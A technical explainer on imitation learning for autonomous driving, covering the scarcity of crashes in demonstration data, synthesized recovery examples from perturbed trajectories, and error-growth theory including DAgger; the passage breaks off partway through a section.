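# Absence of crashes in driving demonstration data and synthesized recovery examples

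## What driving records contain and what they leave out

Imitation learning is a way to build a self-driving system from recordings of people driving. A company fits cars with cameras and other sensors, skilled drivers take them through ordinary traffic, and engineers train a neural network to reproduce what the drivers did. The approach goes back at least to ALVINN, a road-following network from the 1980s. It remains popular because recordings are plentiful and engineers don't have to define good driving explicitly.

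Good drivers rarely crash, so their recordings contain almost no collisions and few of the moments just before one. A network that only copies these drivers gets little information about how to escape danger and even less about how bad a crash would be. Developers add that information themselves by altering recorded trajectories, penalizing collisions during training, writing safety rewards for simulated driving and building scenarios meant to cause crashes.

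### How a network learns to drive from recordings

Training produces a *policy*, a rule that maps what the car perceives to a planned trajectory or a control command. Engineers call the car that the policy drives the *ego vehicle*, to distinguish it from other road users.

The simplest training method is *behavior cloning*, which adjusts the policy to give a high probability to the action the expert took in each recorded situation. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives the goal as maximizing the average of log π(a|s), where s is a recorded state, a is the expert's action in it, and π(a|s) is the probability the policy assigns to that action. The formula has no term for collisions, delay or traffic law, so an action counts as correct only because the expert took it.

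*Reinforcement learning* starts from a *reward function*, which gives states and actions numerical scores, and looks for the policy with the highest expected total score over time. A developer can state directly that hitting a pedestrian is bad by giving it a low score, though someone must choose how low.

Developers test policies in two ways. In an *open-loop* test, they give the policy a recorded situation and measure how far its planned trajectory is from the one the human drove. The next situation also comes from the recording, however poor the plan was. In a *closed-loop* test, in a simulator or on a road, the policy's output moves the car, which changes what the policy receives next.

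A driving network can score well at stop signs in an open-loop test and still drive through them in closed loop. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a network built at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, that takes the car's own recent motion as one of its inputs. In the recordings, a car close to a stop sign is already slowing down, so the network can predict the stop by extending the slowdown, without using the sign. In closed loop, the recent motion comes from the network's own driving, so no expert has begun to brake and the car doesn't stop. Bansal and colleagues hid the motion history in half of the training examples to keep the network from relying on it.

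The broader problem is called *distribution shift*, which means that the situations in the training data differ from those the policy encounters when it drives. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) explains that training minimizes error on states the expert visited, but in use the policy's small errors carry it into states the expert never demonstrated. Its errors tend to be larger there, which takes it further from the expert's states, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the length of the drive.

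After training on 30 million examples by imitation alone, ChauffeurNet drove smoothly in situations close to the recordings. But it got stuck behind or hit a vehicle parked at the side of a narrow street, although there was room to go around it. Waymo's *Learning to Drive*, a plain-language account of the same work, also reports that the network could not recover after straying from its path on a curved road.

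### How many crashes sixty days should contain

The 30 million examples come from about 60 days of continuous driving, or 5.2 million seconds. That is roughly six examples per second, so most are near copies of their neighbors. The number of crashes to expect in the data depends on the distance driven, not the number of examples.

Sixty days is 1,440 hours. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) offers one guide to average speed. Its dataset, assembled at the chipmaker NVIDIA, covers over 400,000 kilometers in just over 8,000 hours, or about 30 miles per hour. At that speed, 60 days of driving would cover 43,200 miles.

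*Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists 6,180,241 police-reported crashes over 3,294,031 million vehicle miles, or about 1.9 crashes per million miles. The rate for any one car is higher because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. The National Safety Council counts 10,945,000 vehicles in those crashes, or 3.3 per million miles. At that rate, the expected number of crashes in a 43,200-mile recording is 0.14. If crashes arrive at random, a recording of this length has about an 87 percent chance of containing none.

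The conclusion holds under less favorable assumptions. Including NSC's estimate of crashes not reported to the police roughly doubles the figure. The table compares ChauffeurNet's 43,200 miles with the 5.6 million miles that Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo used in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025).

| Kind of crash | Vehicles involved per million miles | Expected in 43,200 miles | Expected in 5.6 million miles |
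|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 3.3 | 0.14 | 19 |
| All, including unreported | 7.1 | 0.31 | 40 |
| Fatal | 0.017 | 0.0007 | 0.09 |

These figures are probably too high because they apply the average American's crash rate to trained drivers. The assumed speed may also be too high. The Waymo collection averaged 12.5 miles per hour over 447,000 hours. At that speed, 60 days of driving would cover 18,000 miles and lead to an expected 0.06 police-reported crashes. Bansal and colleagues report that their data contained no real collisions.

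A whole fleet's records should contain a few crashes. But 19 crashes among the 59.8 million half-minute segments in the Waymo collection would be one segment in about three million, and most would be minor, since 72 percent of the crashes in the NHTSA count injured nobody. Fatal crashes are too rare to expect even at this scale. On average, a single car would have to drive about 59 million miles to have one, or 225 years nonstop at 30 miles per hour.

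Near-misses are more common than crashes, but still rare. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, lists them with collisions and extreme cut-ins as events that are "exceedingly sparse" in real driving logs. Developers could ask their drivers to produce some, but Waymo notes the danger of having people steer toward collisions or climb curbs so that a network can learn how to recover.

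### The missing action and the missing cost

The absence of crashes leaves two separate gaps.

One gap in driving records is how to respond to dangerous situations. Suppose the ego vehicle has drifted toward the curb and points slightly the wrong way, or a van has pulled out in front of it, leaving two seconds to react. Some steering and braking command is best in that state, but no recorded driver was in it, so behavior cloning has no target to copy. The policy still outputs a command, extrapolated from calmer situations. Lu and colleagues expect such responses to be unpredictable, and add that in complex interactions even the existing human examples may be poor.

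Driving records also contain little information about how bad a crash is. Bansal and colleagues observe that, without real collisions in the data, "the idea of avoiding collisions is implicit" and will not generalize well.

A driver is waiting to turn across traffic when a gap appears. Going now would save a few seconds, which we can score as 1 unit, but it would also add p to the probability of a crash. If C is the harm from a crash in the same units, going is worth 1 − pC and waiting is worth 0. The driver waits. If the driver chose sensibly, pC is greater than 1, so C is greater than 1/p.

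If p is one in a thousand, the observation establishes only that C exceeds 1,000. A penalty of ten thousand makes going worth −9, and a penalty of ten billion makes it worth about minus ten million. Waiting is better under both, so no number of recordings of this same choice will distinguish them. But the two penalties produce different driving at a gap where the added risk is one in a million. Going is worth 0.99 under the smaller penalty, so the car goes, and −9,999 under the larger one, so the car waits.

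Drivers also take gaps, and those choices put an upper bound on C. If a driver accepts an added risk q for the same saving, C is below 1/q. The recordings contain many such choices, but a log includes only the gap and the choice, not the risk. Establishing from crash-free passes alone, with 95 percent confidence, that q is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 passes through comparable gaps. People also misjudge small risks, so even a reliable value for q would bound C only for a driver who had judged the risk correctly.

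More generally, if the demonstrated driving is best under some reward function, it remains best when the reward is lowered by any amount on states it never enters, because its own total stays the same and no alternative's total rises. The same behavior can therefore be best under reward functions that differ only on unvisited states. Theorems on reward identifiability make this precise. The equivalence is exact for a recording that contains no crash, but only approximate for a real driver, who runs a small risk of entering crash states.

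The absence of crashes also affects systems that learn to grade trajectories. Many recent policies propose several candidate paths and use a learned scorer to pick one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* that such a scorer needs examples on both sides of the boundary between safe and unsafe to learn where it lies, and expert drivers seldom go near it.

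Driving records can lack both examples of how to recover and a measure of how bad failure is, and adding one does not supply the other. Footage of an instructor catching a skid would show the right steering but not how bad it would be to fail. A reward function with a penalty of ten billion does specify how bad failure is, possibly absurdly, but it doesn't provide the steering angle needed to recover.

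### What more ordinary driving adds

Collecting ten times as many miles of ordinary driving adds roughly ten times as many near-misses, but also roughly ten times as much uneventful lane-keeping. In the NVIDIA dataset, Naumann and colleagues classed 91.8 percent of the driving as lane-keeping, 5.2 percent as turns and 3 percent as lane changes. More data helps even less with estimating C, the cost of a crash, because raising its lower bound tenfold requires a driver who declines a risk ten times smaller and some way of knowing that the risk was that small.

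For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo driving for rare and challenging situations such as debris on the road, construction zones and sudden cut-ins. Automated filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 percent, and human reviewers then discarded some 70 percent of those. That left 0.03 percent of the original miles, and nearly all of it was presumably difficult driving that ended safely.

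Several groups have tested whether policies improve with more recorded data. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained on up to 4 million demonstrations, about 30,000 hours, in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. In open-loop tests, error fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of −0.188, so ten times the data cuts the error by about 35 percent. They found no such law in closed-loop simulation, where the safety score rose quickly at first and then slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Their explanation is that small improvements in matching the expert's path make little difference to safety in most scenes.

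Naumann and colleagues found steeply diminishing returns from more training data even in open-loop tests. Extrapolating from 8,192 hours, they estimated that reducing the error in the predicted end position by 1 percent would take about 4,000 more hours, and by 5 percent about 273,000. Their larger network needed considerably less data, matching the smaller one's best result with around 3,000 hours. In closed-loop tests, however, the distance the car drove before leaving the drivable area stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at about one kilometer. These tests covered only two highway scenes with little traffic, so they provide no direct evidence about collisions, but the result suggests that distribution shift can limit a policy's performance even when the task is to stay in a lane.

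The best evidence on the other side comes from Baniodeh and colleagues, who had by far the most data. As they scaled up model size, data and computing power together, closed-loop failures fell steadily, roughly as a power law. The comparison is more controlled than most because they held the architecture fixed and tuned every model to be about equally assertive. But they counted a simulated drive as a failure if the policy caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the fall could come mostly from better-matched progress. The result is therefore good evidence that scale improves closed-loop driving, but weaker evidence that it reduces crashes.

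In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained behavior-cloning policies on successively larger sets of scenes and found that closed-loop gains, including those in collisions and road departures, leveled off after about 20,000 scenes. They then trained linear classifiers, or probes, on the networks' internal activations to predict where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. With more data, the networks got better at discounting distant, irrelevant vehicles, but in near-collisions they still registered the relevant vehicle too late. When the researchers corrected the mistaken prediction inside the network, its plan shifted toward a safer path. The policies therefore had some ability to avoid a collision but did not predict it in time.

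Changing the mix of driving data may be more efficient than adding more of it. Zheng and colleagues picked two scenario types on which their policy did badly and increased their share of the data while holding the total fixed. Doubling the examples improved open-loop accuracy in those scenarios by 9.7 to 16.9 percent, and quadrupling them improved it by 22.8 to 32.9 percent. In some cases this took only hundreds of extra demonstrations. But when Lu and colleagues trained a cloned policy on only the hardest 1 percent of their scenes, it did significantly worse than one trained on all of them, so imitation seems to need a large body of normal driving as well.

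Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, ran a closed-loop comparison on rare events such as work zones and unusual vehicles. Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA driving model, collided in 58.8 percent of runs before further training. Training it on 10,000 randomly chosen clips lowered the rate to 11.1 percent, and adding clips of rare events lowered it to zero. The first improvement suggests that ordinary driving data can contribute to safety, although some of the gain may come from adapting a general model to the test's cameras and roads. Adding more rare clips, this time from a Waymo dataset, raised the collision rate to 5.6 percent. The increase came at complex intersections, where Liu and colleagues found that the new clips underrepresented the situations in the test. The sample is small, with 53 events and two runs of each, but the result agrees with the other studies that the choice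 of clips matters as well as their number.

Targeted collection of this kind helps with the first gap, because a clip of a driver threading through a work zone gives the policy an action to copy in a difficult state. It helps much less with the second, because a driver who gets through safely adds at most another bound on how bad a crash would be. It also can't easily reach the states that only a policy's own mistakes would produce. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SimScale*, call scaling up real data alone inefficient for this reason. They instead kept the stock of real recordings fixed and added simulated drives that begin off course, and their policies' benchmark scores rose as the simulated share grew.

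## Recovery examples made by altering recorded drives

Developers can turn one safe drive into many off-course ones, because a recording of a car in the middle of its lane contains almost everything needed to work out how the road would look from half a meter to the left. They apply a *perturbation*, a deliberate change that puts the ego vehicle where the human driver never was, and pair the new situation with a path back to normal driving. This pair is called a *recovery example*. Constructing the off-course view is mostly geometry, but choosing the path back is harder because the recording doesn't show one.

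### Shifted images and offset cameras

Dean Pomerleau trained the ALVINN network to steer Carnegie Mellon University's test van using a few minutes of a person's driving. The person kept to the middle of the road, so the training data had no examples of how to get back there. In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau explains that he first considered having the driver swerve on purpose. But someone would have had to switch learning off whenever the van left its lane and on again as it returned, or the network would have learned to swerve as well as to recover. Swerving in enough different places would also have been slow, and dangerous in traffic.

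Pomerleau altered the camera images instead. Software made 14 more images from each one, showing the road as it would look with the van up to 0.6 meters to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees. Using the camera's position and assuming flat ground, the software calculated which spot on the road each pixel showed and where that spot would appear from the new position. He chose the range by trial and error. An earlier version, in his *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, only shifted the image, in steps of 0.25 meters up to 1.75 meters each way. His *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes random shifts of up to 1.25 meters combined with rotations.

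Each altered image also needed a new steering direction. Pomerleau used a rule called pure pursuit, which picks the point the human driver was steering toward, a fixed distance ahead, and follows the circular arc that reaches it. If *l* is the distance ahead, and *d* is how far the van would miss the point by driving straight, the radius of the arc is

r = (l² + d²) / 2d.

If the human was driving straight, a sideways shift *s* and a rotation θ give d = cos θ · (s + l tan θ). On a bend, the formula has an extra term for the curve of the human's path.

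Pomerleau found that looking ahead by the distance covered in two to three seconds gave stable steering. At 50 kilometers per hour, the van covers about 32 meters in 2.3 seconds, so the rule assigns an arc with a radius of about 511 meters to an image that shows the van 1 meter off center. He compared the rule with a study of human drivers, who responded to the same displacement with radii from 511 to 1,194 meters. He reports a radius of 594 meters for the rule, although the formula gives about 511 with these inputs. Both values are similar to the sharper corrections that human drivers made.

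Shifting an image leaves a strip with no data. Pomerleau's first method filled each missing pixel from the nearest visible patch of ground, which smeared the lane markings sideways. The length of the smear was closely related to the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by it. Real camera images have no smear, so the network drove poorly. When Pomerleau filled the strip along the direction of travel instead, the average steering error on 100 real images fell by 37 percent.

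In a driving test on a bike path, a network trained only on the original images soon ran off the right side. One trained on the altered images completed the 100-meter course, though it averaged 29 centimeters right of center with a standard deviation of 63 centimeters. Adding a varied store of older examples reduced those figures to 3 and 15 centimeters. The altered images helped, but the test did not isolate the effect of learning to recover. Pomerleau attributes the first network's failure to overlearning the long right turn at the end of the training stretch, and altered images also counteract overlearning by adding variety.

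The same approach can add events as well as positions. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, notes that a four-minute training run includes few if any passing cars, and that the network could drive erratically in such rare situations. He modeled the appearance of these situations by hand and added them to the training images. A network trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles at speeds of up to 55 miles per hour.

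NVIDIA reduced the need for image repair by using more cameras. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski et al., 2016) describes a car with three cameras behind the windshield. The left and right cameras recorded roughly what the center camera would have seen if the car were off to one side. They gave only two fixed offsets, so software still had to generate the shifts in between and all rotations. The steering label for each altered image was the command that would return the car to its proper position and direction in two seconds. The trained network drove with the center camera alone.

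*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a retrospective on the project, traces the arrangement to three GoPro cameras that the team fixed to a car's hood with suction cups. In that first experiment, the network only had to classify an image as coming from the left, center or right camera, and the engineers themselves supplied the steering angle back toward the center for the images.

### Disturbing the car while a person drives

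With noise injection, software nudges the car off its line during recording and the human driver brings it back, so the data contain a real off-course view and a real response to it. DART, a 2017 method by Laskey and colleagues, adds such noise to the expert's driving, as *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* notes. Codevilla and colleagues applied the idea to driving in 2018. Because the injected steering is known, they could leave it out and train on the driver's corrections, which solves the problem that deterred Pomerleau from swerving deliberately.

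On a real road, the disturbances must be small enough to be safe. They also reflect the developers' guess about which mistakes the policy will make. The DAgger method instead has an expert label the situations that the policy's own driving produces.

### ChauffeurNet's altered trajectories

Bansal and colleagues could produce the altered inputs more easily because ChauffeurNet takes a drawn top-down map instead of camera images. The map shows other road users as boxes, so moving the ego vehicle only requires redrawing the map around its new position.

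Bansal and colleagues take a recorded stretch of driving and keep its start and end fixed. Near the midpoint, they move the car a random distance of up to 0.5 meters forward or back and up to 0.5 meters left or right, and turn it by a random angle of up to 60 degrees either way. They then fit a smooth path through the start, the altered midpoint and the end. They discard paths that curve too sharply to be practical, but keep those that hit another road user or leave the road. In training, each altered example counts one tenth as much as a real one.

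For example, suppose a car drives straight along its lane at 10 meters per second. Let x be the distance along the lane and y the distance to the left of its center, both in meters. The car is at (−20, 0) two seconds before the midpoint, at (0, 0) at the midpoint and at (20, 0) two seconds after it. ChauffeurNet predicts ten positions at intervals of 0.2 seconds, so its target also covers two seconds. Now suppose the random draw moves the midpoint to (0, 0.5) and turns the car 5 degrees to the left. If we use a cubic curve for the return, with u = x/20, its equation is

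y = 0.5(2u³ − 3u² + 1) + 1.75(u³ − 2u² + u),

where 1.75 is 20 times the tangent of 5 degrees.

| Distance along the lane, x | Recorded y | Altered y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

The car first moves farther left, because it is pointing that way, and then comes back. The curve is tightest at the beginning, where its radius is about 40 meters. At this speed, the sideways acceleration there is a quarter of gravity, which is firm but feasible. From the displaced car, the end point that used to be straight ahead is 2.2 meters to the right. The network is trained with the displaced view as input and the return path as target.

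For a turn of 60 degrees, the same construction would swing the car 5.5 meters to the left, with a tightest radius of about 5 meters. Driving that curve at 10 meters per second would take twice the acceleration of gravity, which is more than ordinary tires can provide. The curvature limit presumably removes many of the larger rotations.

Even a small perturbation can cause a collision. Suppose the ego vehicle is 2 meters wide and a van is parked at x = 4, with its near side 1.5 meters to the right of the lane's center. The human driver passed it with 0.5 meters to spare. If the random draw is the mirror image of the one above, the car moves 0.67 meters to the right and overlaps the van by 0.17 meters. Bansal and colleagues keep such examples so that the network can encounter collisions during training and, with the help of separate penalties, learn to avoid them.

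The altered examples help with recovery. In 20 simulated tests that started the car from a displaced position on a curved road, a network trained to imitate only recorded drives never recovered, while one that also imitated altered trajectories recovered in half of the cases.

### Choosing the path back

In the van example, the network's target label is a fitted curve that runs into the van. A network trained only to imitate would learn to do the same. A careful driver would brake or straighten out sooner, but the curve has to reach the recorded end point on schedule, which rules out slowing down. Returning promptly to the original path is usually sensible in light traffic, but it is much less clearly right when another car has pulled alongside.

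A *pseudo-expert* is a program that supplies the target path where no human demonstration exists. Pomerleau's pure-pursuit rule and NVIDIA's two-second return are simple examples. Both assume that a displaced car should promptly rejoin the line the human was driving, and neither takes other vehicles into account. The developers also chose how quickly the car should return. A longer return period would make the steering gentler but leave the car out of position for longer.

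Altered trajectories can also teach the network to swerve. Each one includes the drift away from the lane as well as the return, and ChauffeurNet takes the car's past positions as an input. With enough altered examples, the network could learn to treat a history of drifting as normal. If any of the outward drift falls within the part the network has to predict, training directly rewards it for leaving the lane. Bansal and colleagues gave these examples one tenth the weight of real ones to avoid "a propensity for perturbed driving." If there were as many altered examples as real ones, they would contribute about 9 percent of the total weight. The choice of one tenth is a judgment, and their experiments don't compare it with other values.

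### SimScale's rendered views

Tian and colleagues applied this approach to policies that use camera images and so need a realistic view from each displaced position. Their system, SimScale, reconstructs recorded streets with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small colored blobs that software can draw from new viewpoints. SimScale models vehicles separately from the background so that it can move them.

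Each simulated example has two four-second parts. In the first, the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path by following one of 16,384 typical human trajectories. It can end up to 20 meters ahead of or behind its recorded position, 2 meters to the side and 20 degrees off its heading. In the second, a pseudo-expert drives on from there. The other vehicles follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, so they can respond to the ego vehicle's new position.

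Training appears to work better when other road users respond to the ego vehicle. Tian and colleagues also generated scenes by *log replay*, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. The larger of two networks they tested scored 46.7 on a benchmark after training with 120,000 responsive scenes, compared with 45.6 after training with 141,000 replayed ones.

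Tian and colleagues compared two pseudo-experts. The recovery-based one searches about 103,000 recorded human trajectories for the one that best fits the displaced car's starting motion and ends where the original driver did. The planner-based one is PDM-Closed, a rule-based driving program that receives the exact positions of surrounding objects. They produced 147,000 scenes with the recovery-based expert and 237,000 with the planner, which more often found a path that passed their checks. They then trained policies on these scenes together with about 100,000 real ones.

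The benchmark, NAVSIM, uses a score called EPDMS. It multiplies terms for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on drivable ground, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights by a weighted average of qualities such as progress and comfort. A zero on any of the multiplied terms makes the score zero. The table gives results on the benchmark's hard test for three kinds of policy. LTF predicts a single path, DiffusionDrive generates several candidates, and GTRS-Dense scores a large fixed set of paths. In the last column, the policy learns from scores for candidate paths in the simulated scenes, without a pseudo-expert path to copy.

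| Policy | Real data only | With recovery-based paths | With planner-based paths | With scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 | 29.8 | 30.2 | – |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 | 30.4 | 32.6 | – |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller | 38.3 | 43.0 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger | 41.9 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 48.0 |

The largest gain, 8.6 points, came from training the smaller GTRS-Dense with scores only, so it doesn't measure how well copying recovery paths works. The two policies that learn by imitation gained 5.8 and 5.1 points from the planner's paths. On the ordinary test of 12,146 real scenes, the largest gain was 2.9 points, for LTF with the planner's paths.

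The hard test may exaggerate the benefit. It has 244 real scenes and 4,164 synthetic ones, which were rendered with Gaussian splatting, as the synthetic training scenes were. Training on rendered images could help a policy cope with rendering flaws as well as with being off course. On the real scenes alone, LTF improved by 5 points, but DiffusionDrive improved by only 0.8. Tian and colleagues also found that scenes from poorer reconstructions were less useful for training, a problem similar to Pomerleau's with smeared lane markings.

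The simulated scenes seem to do more than make up for missing real data. When Tian and colleagues varied the number of real scenes from 10,000 to 100,000 and kept the ratio of simulated to real data fixed, the benefit of simulation did not noticeably shrink.

### Why the planner usually did better

The recovery-based expert always heads for the place the human driver reached, so ten different displaced starting positions in one scene give ten paths to the same endpoint. Tian and colleagues argue that this limits how much a model can learn from additional examples. The planner can pick a different destination for each start, and it sometimes finds a way through when returning to the human's path isn't feasible. The planner's data also covered more scenes, but that doesn't fully explain its better results, because performance with recovery-based paths leveled off earlier and at a lower score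 as the data grew. Recovery-based paths had an advantage only with small amounts of simulated data, perhaps because they resemble the real driving and are easier to learn.

I'd expect some of the planner's advantage to come from the benchmark as well.

 

The planner chooses paths using rules and a cost function, and EPDMS also scores driving by rules. A policy that copies the planner may therefore score well partly because the planner and EPDMS use similar criteria for good driving.

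Policies can also learn faults from the planner's paths. After LTF was trained on these paths, its score for consistent, comfortable driving on the hard test's synthetic scenes fell from 70.6 to 42.9. LTF made much better progress with the planner's paths than with recovery-based ones, but it avoided at-fault collisions less often, scoring 85.5 against 88.9, and stayed on drivable ground less often. PDM-Closed itself is far from an ideal teacher, scoring only 51.3 on the hard test despite having exact positions.

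Recovery examples can also conflict, because there can be several reasonable ways to recover. If one example passes an obstacle on the left and a similar one passes it on the right, a policy that predicts a single path may learn the average, which runs into the obstacle. LTF's performance began to decline once there was as much simulated data as real data, which Tian and colleagues attribute to conflicting examples. DiffusionDrive, which can represent several possible paths, kept improving.

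Models seem to learn somewhat different things from the two pseudo-experts. Averaging the scores from three versions of the larger GTRS-Dense, one trained with recovery-based paths, one with planner-based paths and one with scores only, raised the result to 50.9, well above the best single version.

### Keeping or removing collisions

Bansal and colleagues keep altered trajectories that collide, but SimScale, by Tian and colleagues, discards any that hit something or leave the road. It then applies a stricter check to the pseudo-expert's path, which must get a full score on every part of EPDMS except progress, where half is enough.

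The difference makes sense given how each system uses its examples. ChauffeurNet is trained with penalties for overlapping other objects, which only have an effect if some examples contain collisions. LTF and DiffusionDrive learn by imitating SimScale's paths, so a path that ended in a collision would be a bad example. GTRS-Dense can learn about collisions without an example that ends in one, because its training includes scores for both good and bad candidate paths.

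Once collisions are removed, however, every remaining example starts from a situation in which the pseudo-expert found a safe way out. A policy trained on them gets no examples of unavoidable crashes, where the best response is to brake hard and hit something more slowly. For a policy that only imitates, the filtered examples help with the missing action but provide no measure of how bad a crash is.

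### A policy that recovered without recovery demonstrations

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* suggests that recovery examples may not always be necessary. Its author trained a small network on about 3.3 hours of driving by the autopilot in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The training set had no dedicated recovery demonstrations and no corrections of the policy's own mistakes. The author still saw the policy steer back and continue after leaving its lane or the road.

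The data did contain some small recoveries. To vary the routes, the author started each of the 448 recordings with the car up to 0.25 meters to one side and turned by up to 3 degrees. The autopilot then had to straighten out, so most recordings probably begin with a slight correction. The author suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that the policy may have generalized from these corrections to larger deviations.

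The task was also easier than ordinary driving. There was no traffic, and the policy received 25 points along the center of the lane ahead, calculated from the simulator's map and the car's exact position. A car that has left the road can get back by steering toward those points. The points can't be the whole explanation, since ChauffeurNet also received a map and a route, and its imitation-only version failed all 20 recovery tests. But the two systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that the varied starting positions explain the different results.

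The CARLA observations are also much weaker evidence than a counted test, because the author did not record how often the policy failed to recover. The report proposes a suitable experiment, which the author has not yet run. It would compare policies trained with no variation in starting position, with the current variation, and with explicit recovery routes. Each policy would start up to 3 meters off center and 30 degrees off course, and have five seconds to return to within half a meter and 5 degrees of the lane's line.

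## Corrections for the policy's own mistakes

A developer who perturbs recorded drives has to guess how the policy will go wrong. If the policy tends to enter left turns too fast, examples that start half a meter off a straight road won't help it much. The developer can instead let the policy drive in simulation, find out which states it reaches, and supply corrections for those states.

In *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on a network that simulates traffic by picking each road user's next half-second movement from a list of 2,048. Further training on randomly perturbed recordings lowered the network's realism score from 0.758 to between 0.731 and 0.756, depending on the type of noise. Training it instead on states from its own driving raised the score to 0.762 at the best settings. They think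 random noise produces too many irrelevant states and too few that the policy would encounter. The gain is small, and the score measures resemblance to human traffic, which only partly reflects safety.

### How errors grow with the length of a drive

The worst case for a cloned policy, in which errors grow with the square of the length of the drive, comes from a 2010 proof by Ross and Bagnell. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, and let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action in a situation taken from the expert's own driving. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. Then

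J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The policy can make its first mistake at any of T steps, with probability ε at each. After that, the car may be somewhere the expert never drove, where a low training error doesn't guarantee good driving. In the worst case, the policy incurs the maximum loss of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most T.

A policy that makes ten decisions per second makes 600 in a one-minute drive, so T is 600. If it errs once in 10,000 decisions on the expert's states, we'd expect only 0.06 mistakes per drive on those states, but the bound on the extra cost is 36. For a two-minute drive, the bound is 144. In some problems the extra cost does grow this fast, though a car that tends to drift back into its lane would do much better.

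The bound improves if the policy matches the expert in the states that the policy itself reaches. Let ε now be the error rate in those states, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. Then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

If the expert can always get back to normal driving within two seconds, u is at most about 20. The bound is then 1.2 for the one-minute drive and 2.4 for the two-minute drive, so it grows in proportion to length. But if a single wrong action can leave the expert unable to recover, as in a crash, u can be as large as T, and the bound for the one-minute drive is 36 again.

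The theorem holds for any cost function in which a step costs at most 1, so it neither needs nor provides an estimate of how bad a crash is. If we let a step in which the car crashes cost a million instead of 1, the cloning bound becomes a million times larger. If one wrong action can cause a crash, u also rises to about a million or more, so slow growth in the number of mistakes is little reassurance.

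Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the error of cloning can grow only linearly with the length of the task if training maximizes the log-probability of the expert's actions. Their result assumes that the expert is deterministic, that one rule covers every time step, and that the network can represent the expert exactly. Under those conditions, querying the expert during training brings no improvement in general.

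However, the theory is less favorable for continuous actions such as steering. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that a cloned policy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system being controlled is stable. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this, but *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* also reports that expert data with good coverage does. This is an argument for including off-course states in the training data, whichever growth rate applies to real driving.

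### DAgger and the cost of asking people

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation," to get the slower growth. It works as follows:

1. Record the expert driving, and train a policy on the recording.
2. Let the policy drive, and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action is right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
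5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also take the controls part of the time in early rounds, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with states a better one would never reach. The near-linear guarantee holds only if the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT and some policy of the chosen type can match the expert well across all the pooled states.

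Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labeled images, and after 15 rounds the policy never fell. A policy trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from farther back, so the data never showed how to get unstuck when right next to one.

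Mistakes had little consequence in either game. The racing game put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall. On a real road, step 2 would mean letting an unfinished policy steer toward curbs and other cars. In *RoaD*, Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025) describe expert interventions in driving as "expensive, unsafe, or infeasible."

Collecting corrections in simulation is safe but still takes a lot of human labor. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues trained on about 137 hours of simulated driving. Labeling ten states per second of it would take about five million human answers, each for a car that the person isn't controlling. In another version of DAgger, a person watches and takes over when necessary, but Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, consider that costly and hard to scale as well. Recent methods therefore replace the human labeler with the original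 recording or a program.

### Keeping the policy near the recording

A recording contains one person's actions along one path through a scene. Those actions remain useful as long as the policy stays close to that path. If the human turned left at an intersection and the policy goes straight, the recorded left turn is no longer a sensible correction.

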